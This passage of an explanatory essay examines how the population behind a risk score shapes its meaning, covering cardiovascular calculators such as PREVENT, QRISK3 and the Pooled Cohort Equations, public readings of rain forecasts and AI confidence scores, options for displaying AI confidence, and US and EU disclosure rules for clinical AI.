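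PREVENT did less well elsewhere. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) summarizes a test on 270,320 patients of four academic health systems. PREVENT's predictions were close to the observed rate at Penn Medicine but too low at Mass General Brigham, Mount Sinai and Vanderbilt. At Mass General Brigham and Mount Sinai, PREVENT was also worse calibrated than the equations it was meant to replace. It underestimated risk more for women at Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt, and more for men at Mount Sinai. A hospital that adopted PREVENT because of the Kaiser results could therefore have made its scores less accurate.

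### From scores to treatment

The guideline in force when PREVENT appeared recommended statins to people with a ten-year risk of at least 7.5%. Anderson and colleagues calculated that using PREVENT with that threshold would reduce the number of eligible adults from 45.4 million to 28.3 million. About 17.3 million people would lose the recommendation, including 4.1 million who were already taking statins. Diao and colleagues estimated the loss at 14.3 million, partly because they counted everyone already on statins as eligible under either calculator.

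Diao and colleagues also projected the consequences of fewer people taking statins and blood pressure drugs. Over ten years, there would be 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes, and 57,800 fewer new cases of diabetes, which statins can cause.

These projections kept the old threshold, but a threshold chosen for one set of scores may not suit another. HCPLive (2025) reported an analysis in which a PREVENT threshold of 4% corresponded closely to the old 7.5%. In March 2026 the two heart associations adopted PREVENT in a new cholesterol guideline and lowered the threshold. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, a review of that guideline, lists 5% to 10% as intermediate risk and anything higher as high risk.

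Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, found that the share of adults aged 30 to 79 eligible for statins rose from 39.8% to 54.3%, even though the average risk score almost halved. The increase came from wider criteria, such as 30-year risk for younger adults and chronic kidney disease. The new risk bands don't explain it, because they put slightly fewer people at intermediate or high risk than the old ones did (28.6% compared with 32.7%).

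### Risk with and without treatment

Many people who aren't taking statins today will start within ten years, and some of them will avoid a heart attack as a result. A calculator fitted to what happened to such people predicts their risk under current medical practice. Their risk if they never took a statin is higher. If statins work equally well for everyone, the two are related by

risk as treated = u × (1 − t × r),

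where u is the risk without statins, t is the share of people who take them and r is the proportion by which statins reduce the risk. With an untreated risk of 10%, half of the people on statins and a reduction of 25%, the risk as treated is 8.75%. Both 10% and 8.75% are correct for the same group of people, because they answer different questions.

A health system estimating how many heart attacks to prepare for needs to know the risk with people's existing treatment included, while a patient deciding whether to start a statin needs to know the untreated risk and how much the drug would lower it. In this example, a statin would lower the patient's risk from 10% to 7.5%. Starting from 8.75%, which already includes the effect of other people's treatment, would give an estimated benefit of 2.2 percentage points instead of 2.5.

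Entering in PREVENT that a patient doesn't currently take statins does not solve this, because that group includes people who will start next year. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) also used Kaiser Permanente records, from 193,885 patients who had not received statins in the previous two years. Over the next ten years, 49% of them filled at least one statin prescription. The study compared predictions with outcomes separately for patients who did and did not receive statins. The table shows the results for patients whose predicted risk was between 7.5% and 10%.

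| Calculator | Average predicted risk | Observed, all patients | Observed, no statins | Observed, some statins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 3.0% |

PREVENT's risk estimates were nearly right for patients overall but far too low for those who never took statins. The older equations were nearly right for that untreated group but gave estimates that were far too high for patients overall. Lee and colleagues conclude that relying on PREVENT alone to decide who should start a statin could leave people undertreated.

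The comparison exaggerates the effect of treatment, so it doesn't show that each calculator is right about its own quantity. Patients who received statins had 55% fewer events than untreated patients in the PREVENT row and 64% fewer in the other row, but Diao and colleagues assume that statins reduce the risk by 25%.

Part of the excess probably comes from how Lee and colleagues sorted the patients. They counted patients as treated if they filled one prescription before any heart attack or stroke, so those who had an early event had less time to qualify. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% risk, spread evenly over ten years, and half of them plan to start a useless pill after five years. Of these 500, 25 have an event before starting the pill and count as untreated. The 475 who take the pill have 25 events, or 5.3%, while the other 525 have 75, or 14.3%. The useless pill therefore appears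 to cut the risk by more than half.

"People who never took a statin" is therefore a reference class that depends partly on the outcome, so nobody can use it when making a prediction. Statins also weren't given at random. Lee and colleagues note that doctors may have prescribed them to patients with extra risks that the calculators miss, which would make the drugs look less effective than they are.

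The formula gives a rough alternative estimate of the risk without statins. The observed rates imply that about 73% of the patients in the PREVENT row received statins. If the drugs reduced their risk by 25%, the untreated risk would be 8.1% ÷ (1 − 0.73 × 0.25) = 9.9%, compared with a prediction of 8.6%. For the Pooled Cohort Equations, the same calculation gives 5.5%, compared with a prediction of 8.7%. Both estimates assume that the treated patients took statins for the full ten years, but most took them for much less, so the untreated risks were probably lower than these estimates. The calculation also leaves out other treatments, such as new blood pressure drugs.

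On these figures, PREVENT underestimates untreated risk, but by much less than the table suggests, and the older Pooled Cohort Equations overestimate it by more. The distinction between treated and untreated risk is sound, but it doesn't make the older equations accurate for these patients.

Following more patients would make the estimate of their risk under the treatment they receive more precise. Estimating their untreated risk would also require evidence of what statins do, such as a randomized trial. Van Calster and colleagues warn about lowering the scores of patients whom treatment protects, and repeated recalibration would lower the scores here as more people take statins.

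### Race as an input

Dropping race was another choice of reference class. The Pooled Cohort Equations have separate versions for Black women, White women, Black men and White men, so the estimates for Black men are based on data from only 1,647 participants. *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations*, which updates the equations with newer data, reports that the original versions gave extreme estimates for 3.9 million Black adults, a third of those eligible. Some of these estimates were 2.5 times those for White adults with otherwise identical risk factors. Small samples may be part of the reason, since chance affects their estimates more.

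Another argument against using race applies even where the sample is large. Diao and colleagues describe race as a social construct and an imprecise proxy for genetics, behavior and the effects of racism. In *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models*, Khan, Greenland and colleagues (2026) advise developers to leave race out to avoid implying that it is biological. They recommend using factors through which social conditions affect health, such as deprivation and blood pressure. The fuller version of PREVENT can include a deprivation index based on a patient's zip code.

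But some researchers feared that removing race would make the predictions less accurate and widen existing gaps in statin prescribing. If Black patients have a higher risk than White patients with the same recorded risk factors, a shared score will be too low for Black patients, and fewer of them will qualify for statins that could help them.

Diao and colleagues report how calibration differed by race in the PREVENT developers' validation data. The calibration slope here is how many percentage points observed risk rises for each percentage-point rise in predicted risk, so 1 is ideal.

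| | Black adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope, Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Calibration slope, PREVENT | 1.26 | 1.06 |
| Fall in share taking or recommended statins | 9.9 points | 8.0 points |

The older equations greatly overestimated risk in both groups, by similar amounts. PREVENT was more accurate for both, but its errors differed more between them. If observed risk were the score multiplied by the slope, a PREVENT score of 6% would correspond to a risk of about 7.6% for Black adults and 6.4% for White adults. At a treatment threshold of 7.5%, neither group would qualify based on the shared score, but only Black adults would qualify based on their group's observed risk.

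Diao and colleagues projected additional heart attacks and strokes in similar shares of Black adults (0.062%) and White adults (0.065%). But they calculated the benefit of treatment from PREVENT's scores. If those scores underestimate risk more for Black adults, the projection also underestimates the increase in heart attacks and strokes among them.

Other populations show less of a gap. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025) compared PREVENT with the older equations in 298,276 patients. The slopes for PREVENT were close to 1 in every racial and ethnic group, while those for the older equations were well below 1. Zhou and colleagues found that PREVENT also ranked Black patients by risk more accurately than the older equations did, even without using race. In the four academic health systems, however, performance by race and ethnicity varied between systems.

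More data could show how large the gap is in a given hospital and whether adding measures of deprivation closes it, but not whether the hospital should use race to correct any gap that remains. Khan, Greenland and colleagues recommend leaving race out of the model but checking its performance by race. A developer who follows this advice and finds a gap has to look for missing risk factors, and may have to accept less accurate scores for one group until they are found. Developers could also reasonably include race if they give more weight to having accurate scores now.

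### The same patient in different models

Two models can disagree about individuals even when they perform equally well overall. Doctors in England use the QRISK calculators to decide whether to offer statins, with a threshold of 10% risk. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, built a series of such models on the records of about 3.9 million patients, starting with the risk factors in QRISK2 and adding more at each step. For women whose risk was between 9% and 10% in the first model, the table gives the range that contained 95% of their scores in each later model.

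| What the model adds | Risk for the same women |
|---|---|
| QRISK2 risk factors only | 9% to 10% |
| Further QRISK3 factors, such as migraine and severe mental illness | 8.0% to 13.5% |
| Alcohol abuse, anxiety, an enlarged heart chamber and use of health services | 7.7% to 16.1% |
| Calendar year | 4.9% to 15.0% |
| Region of England | 4.6% to 15.5% |
| Individual estimates of missing measurements instead of averages | 4.4% to 16.3% |

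The C statistic barely changed, at 0.86 for the first model and 0.87 for the last. The usual confidence interval didn't reveal the effect of choosing what to include in the model either, because it covers only the chance error in fitting a given model. For these women, it ran from about 9.1% to 9.9% in the first model.

Calendar year made the largest difference. New cases of cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% a year, or roughly half over 17 years. A model that doesn't include the date averages over the whole period, so it overestimates the risk of recent patients. Pate and colleagues estimated that a model using only QRISK2's risk factors would put 6.7 million people in England at or above the 10% threshold, and that about 3.8 million of them would fall below it under the final model.

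The spread of statins could explain some of the decline, so part of the lower risk may again be an effect of treatment. But the rate also fell by about 6% a year among people already taking statins, so other causes must have contributed. To the extent that they did, accounting for the date also improves the estimate of untreated risk.

Most of the models in this series differ in the patient information they use. A woman's risk might be 9.5% based on her QRISK2 factors and 15% once the model includes her heavy drinking, and a doctor who knows about the drinking should use the second figure. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* (2019) reports that individual risks also changed substantially once researchers allowed for differences between general practices.

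Disagreement is harder to explain when the models use the same inputs. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 prediction methods on 3.66 million English patients. All but one used the same risk factors as QRISK3. The methods had C statistics of about 0.87 and nearly equal Brier scores, but other models gave very different scores to patients whose QRISK3 risk was 9.5% to 10.5%.

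| Model | Risk for the same patients |
|---|---|
| QRISK3 | 9.5% to 10.5% |
| A random forest, which averages many decision trees | 2.9% to 9.2% |
| A neural network | 2.4% to 7.2% |

Of the 223,815 patients whom QRISK3 placed above a 7.5% threshold, 57.8% would fall below it under another model.

Some of this is error. Many patients left their general practice before ten years had passed, and several of the machine-learning models counted them as healthy for the whole period. As a result, these models predicted too few events, which Li and colleagues confirmed by comparing the predictions with observed rates. The mistake hardly affected the Brier score, because most patients had a low risk and contributed little to it either way.

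This error explains why the neural network's scores are lower than QRISK3's, but not why they vary threefold among patients to whom QRISK3 gives about the same risk. When Li and colleagues removed the patients who had left, the predictions changed in size, but the inconsistency between them remained. It also persisted when they changed the number of risk factors or tested the models in different regions.

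Researchers can find some of these errors by following the patients on whom two models disagree and counting how many have events. They can then correct the model whose predictions didn't match the observed rate, as in Roth and colleagues' procedure for reconciling models.

The same kind of count can test the two US calculators. For the 14.3 million people who would have lost their statin recommendation, Diao and colleagues give a median risk of 10.4% under the Pooled Cohort Equations and 5.3% under PREVENT. Following about 2,500 such people would measure a rate of around 7% to within one percentage point, enough to tell the two predictions apart. But the count would take ten years, and it would describe people who began follow-up under today's treatments. It would also measure risk under whatever treatment people received, so a patient who wanted to know their risk without a statin would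 still need evidence about the drug itself.

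## Should a displayed score name its population?

A patient who sees a heart risk of 10% usually isn't told which calculator produced it or whose records the calculator was built from. People who see an AI confidence score of 80% also aren't told which population it was calibrated for. They have to guess what the number is a percentage of, and research on weather forecasts shows that people guess differently.

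### What a 30% chance of rain means to people

For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. The choices were that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

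About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, compared with between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities. In all four European cities, the most popular answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and the meteorologists' meaning was most often picked as the least appropriate of the three. Apart from New York, cities with longer experience of these forecasts were no more likely to have people who read them correctly. Dutch forecasts, for example, had included the chance of rain since 1975. The Dutch weather service's own explanation linked the percentage both to the forecaster's certainty and to how many regions would get rain.

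Murphy and colleagues had earlier surveyed 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, and published the results in 1980. Only 3% chose the time reading and 3% the area reading, but 56% thought the forecast was about rain somewhere in the area, when it was about rain at any particular point. Murphy's team concluded that people misunderstood which event the forecast described. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people also need to know the class of cases the probability refers to. The two surveys offered different answers to choose from, which may explain much of the difference in results.

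The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes a later American study that again found people taking the percentage in a rain forecast as the share of the area or the time that would have rain. Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* reports that the study questioned 450 college students and that its lead researcher, Susan Joslyn, said only about half of people know the correct meaning.

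Misreading a rain forecast may do little harm. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella, the average was 56% for those who understood the forecast correctly, 54% for those who took the percentage as a share of time and 51% for those who took it as a share of the area. Mistakes about a drug can matter more. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that they had a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem on Prozac. The psychiatrist meant that three to five patients in ten would have a problem, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters. Someone who sees 80% confidence beside a long AI answer could similarly think that 80% of its statements are true.

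Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest adding to a forecast of a 30% chance of rain that it rains after three in ten such forecasts, and that the percentage doesn't refer to the area, duration or amount of rain. They didn't test this wording. The equivalent for an AI score would be "eight in ten answers with this score are right", which explains what the percentage counts but not whose questions the developer counted. In the example of the thousand answers, the rate for a medical question from group B could still be 80%, 70%, 65% or 47.5%.

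### How people read an AI's confidence

Most users see no score and judge a model's confidence by how it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 native English speakers in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants tended to overestimate accuracy. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities on the same answers.

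Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers spread them fairly evenly across levels of model confidence, so questions the models were unsure about made up a larger share than in the full multiple-choice test. The models got between 50% and 63% of the selected questions right. A participant who judged by a model's usual accuracy, and was right about it, could still have overestimated the model on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain the gap in AUROC, because the models and the participants were judging the same answers.

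Participants gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure" and higher ones when it was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the estimates for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, those estimates were better calibrated and better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Participants' own answers to the questions didn't improve, probably because few of them knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one.

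Words have another disadvantage for a system with users in many countries, because readers of different languages may take the same intended level of certainty to mean different probabilities. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of certainty in seven languages. Between seven and ten native speakers of each language gave the lowest and highest probability they thought each answer expressed. The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high probabilities to the least certain answers, and Japanese speakers gave relatively low ones to the most certain. Because each language had few readers and different phrases, the study can't separate differences in how people interpret certainty from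 differences in the model's wording.

Terranova and colleagues also compared ways of getting a confidence score from 23 versions of open models. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, the percentages they wrote were the worst, and verbal expressions of confidence fell in between. None of these measures reliably matched what readers understood. A developer could therefore recalibrate a score correctly for Italian speakers, then lose the benefit by turning it into a phrase that sounds more confident to those speakers than the score is.

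People also extend what they learn about a model to questions they haven't tried. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research on this habit by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan. The habit works reasonably well for judging friends. A friend who is fussy about grammar, for example, is probably also good at constructing sentences. A user who sees "80% accurate" may similarly apply the figure to every subject.

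### Four ways to display the score

The table compares four displays that a user in group B might see after asking the model a medical question. The third column gives the number of marked answers a developer would need to estimate every rate behind the display to within 5 percentage points. The last column gives the largest error across all combinations of group and topic.

| Display | What this user sees | Marked answers needed | What the system must know | Largest error |
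|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 80% across all users and questions | 250 | Nothing | 32.5 points |
| Group score | 65% for users in group B | 490 | The user's group | 17.5 points |
| Question-type score | 70% on medical questions | 460 | The topic | 22.5 points |
| Range across classes | 48% to 80%, depending on the comparison | 870 | The group and the topic | Depends on how the user reads it |

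The overall score measures how the model does on average, which is useful for comparing it with another model but doesn't help the user decide whether to trust a particular answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. It separates right answers from wrong ones so imperfectly that it would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. Labeling the 80% "across all users and questions" at least warns the user that the score isn't specific to the answer they are reading.

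The group score is closer to the truth for this user, but it requires personal information. The developer can avoid collecting that from everyone by showing the rates for both groups and letting users find their own, but it would still need to know the user's group for each of the 490 marked answers. Naming the group can also suggest that being in it causes the errors, when the cause may be the language of the question. The group score is also still too low for the group's non-medical questions.

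The question-type score needs no personal details, because the topic is usually clear from the question. It differs from the rate for a combination of group and topic by 12 points on average, compared with 10 for the group score and 13 for the overall score. But it hides the difference between groups, so the user in group B sees 70% for an answer with a 47.5% chance of being right.

A range shows the user that the choice of class matters, but it is easy to misread. Someone who takes the middle of 48% to 80% will expect 64%, well above the rate for medical questions from group B. The range also looks like a margin of error, but unlike a margin of error, it would not narrow if the developer collected more answers, because the classes have different rates.

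A narrow range can be worse. A developer with separate records for groups and topics, but none for the two combined, would show a range of 65% to 70%. The user would see two sources of evidence that nearly agree, but the actual rate would be far below both figures.

When the developer has enough data on the combination of group and topic, showing 47.5% with the words "for medical questions from group B" is better than any of the four displays. With less data or no personal information, the question-type score is a reasonable default. This ranking comes from arithmetic, not from evidence about how users would interpret the displays. Neither the rain study nor the two studies of AI confidence showed people a score with its population named. A direct test would give different users different displays, ask them how many of the next ten medical answers will be right, and record which answers they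 check.

### Informing users or swaying them

All four rates for the medical question are true, so a provider can mislead users without showing a false number. If it earns more when people rely on its answers, it could look up the rates for all users, the topic, the group, and the group and topic together, and display the highest for each question.

| | Share right | Rates available | Score shown |
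|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, medical | 85% | 80%, 70%, 90%, 85% | 90% |
| Group A, other | 95% | 80%, 90%, 90%, 95% | 95% |
| Group B, medical | 47.5% | 80%, 70%, 65%, 47.5% | 80% |
| Group B, other | 82.5% | 80%, 90%, 65%, 82.5% | 90% |

Each displayed score is the true accuracy rate for some class of questions that includes the one asked, but the scores average 89.5% and only 80% of the answers are right. An auditor who checked the calibration of the displayed scores would find that this provider overstates its accuracy.

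A second provider shows everyone the overall score of 80% because it knows that users in group B would stop asking medical questions if they saw 47.5%. Its scores are perfectly calibrated over all thousand answers, so the auditor would find nothing wrong.

A rule could require providers to fix the class in advance. This would stop the first provider if the rule covered the classes themselves, since a provider could also commit in advance to always showing the highest rate. It wouldn't stop the second provider, which never changes its class. The rule also has to allow for improvement. A developer who discovers that accuracy depends on language should be able to use language in later scores, and readers could check a dated public record of such changes to see whether they always raised the scores.

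Requiring providers to disclose the class doesn't stop the second provider either, because it can truthfully add "across all users and questions" to its 80%. A user in group B then knows that the score is broad, but not that the provider has a much lower figure for questions like theirs. To solve the problem, the provider would have to disclose that lower figure too.

A stricter test is whether users would accept the class as relevant if they knew what the provider knows. Someone with a medical question who saw all four rates would have little reason to prefer 80%, so the second provider fails this test. But the provider decides what users would accept, and it has an interest in the answer. It could reduce this problem by showing the alternatives to a sample of users and publishing their choices. Some users might also object to a class for reasons other than accuracy, as some patients might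 object to a risk score that uses their race. The provider can honestly give them the question-type score if it discloses on the display that the score ignores the group.

A provider can choose a class to influence someone and still be honest. A clinic that hopes more patients will take statins may show them their risk without treatment, which they need to know to make that decision. A provider can test its choice by asking whether it would use the same class if the score pushed people the other way. The clinic could say yes, unlike the second provider. Developers who use human-aligned calibration could also say yes, because they adjust scores to the user's own confidence to improve decisions in either direction, though they should tell users about the adjustment. A teacher who shows students overly cautious scores to reduce their overconfidence would fail this test even if the students benefited,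 so the teacher should explain what the scores are for.

### What developers have to disclose

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give the organizations that use them instructions stating the system's purpose and its accuracy in testing. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe its performance for the specific groups it is meant for and give relevant information about the test data. A hospital could use this to check whether a system had been tested on patients like its own. Article 13 doesn't require anyone to put the information next to a score that a patient sees, and a general chatbot answering everyday questions would not normally count as high-risk.

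The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply by August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the deadline to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that wants the information in December 2026 may therefore have to make it a condition of purchase.

The United States already has a more detailed requirement, but it is about to end. Since January 2025, certified health records software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis score, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The list, reproduced in Health Samurai's *Source attributes*, includes where the developer tested the tool outside its original data, who ran the test, how representative the patients were, and how relevant the training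 data are to the intended setting. The California Attorney General compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels in a February 2026 letter about the plan to drop them.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies the software, nevertheless removed the requirement in its HTI-5 rule, published on October 28, 2026. The requirement remains in force until December 28, which GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives as the rule's main effective date. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports critics' warning that this would abolish the only federal transparency rule for clinical AI inside certified health records, which more than 96% of US hospitals use. From December 28, a hospital that wants to know whose data a vendor used to test its sepsis score will have to ask the vendor.

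### If users ignore the label

ONC dropped the model cards partly because clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients. The same objection applies to any note about a score's population. If users ignore the note, it adds clutter and lets the developer blame them for misreading the number.

Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the cards but argues that clinicians were never the main readers. Many commenters on the proposed rule opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards serve the hospital teams who choose AI tools and monitor their safety. Those teams can compare the tested population with the hospital's own patients once, before anyone sees a score, and can later check the vendor's figures against actual outcomes.

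This reply works for hospitals, but someone using a chatbot at home has no such team. Some evidence about what busy readers want comes from *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026), a reanalysis of interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on a result in their own work. A message like "Right about half the time on medical questions from users like you, so check with a pharmacist" would come closer to meeting that need than a linked page of test results.

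Some readers will look only at the number, even if the label is short. For them, the choice of population matters more than the label. A user in group B who reads only "47.5%" will still be properly cautious about the drug dose, but one who reads only "80%" and skips the words "across all users and questions" will not.
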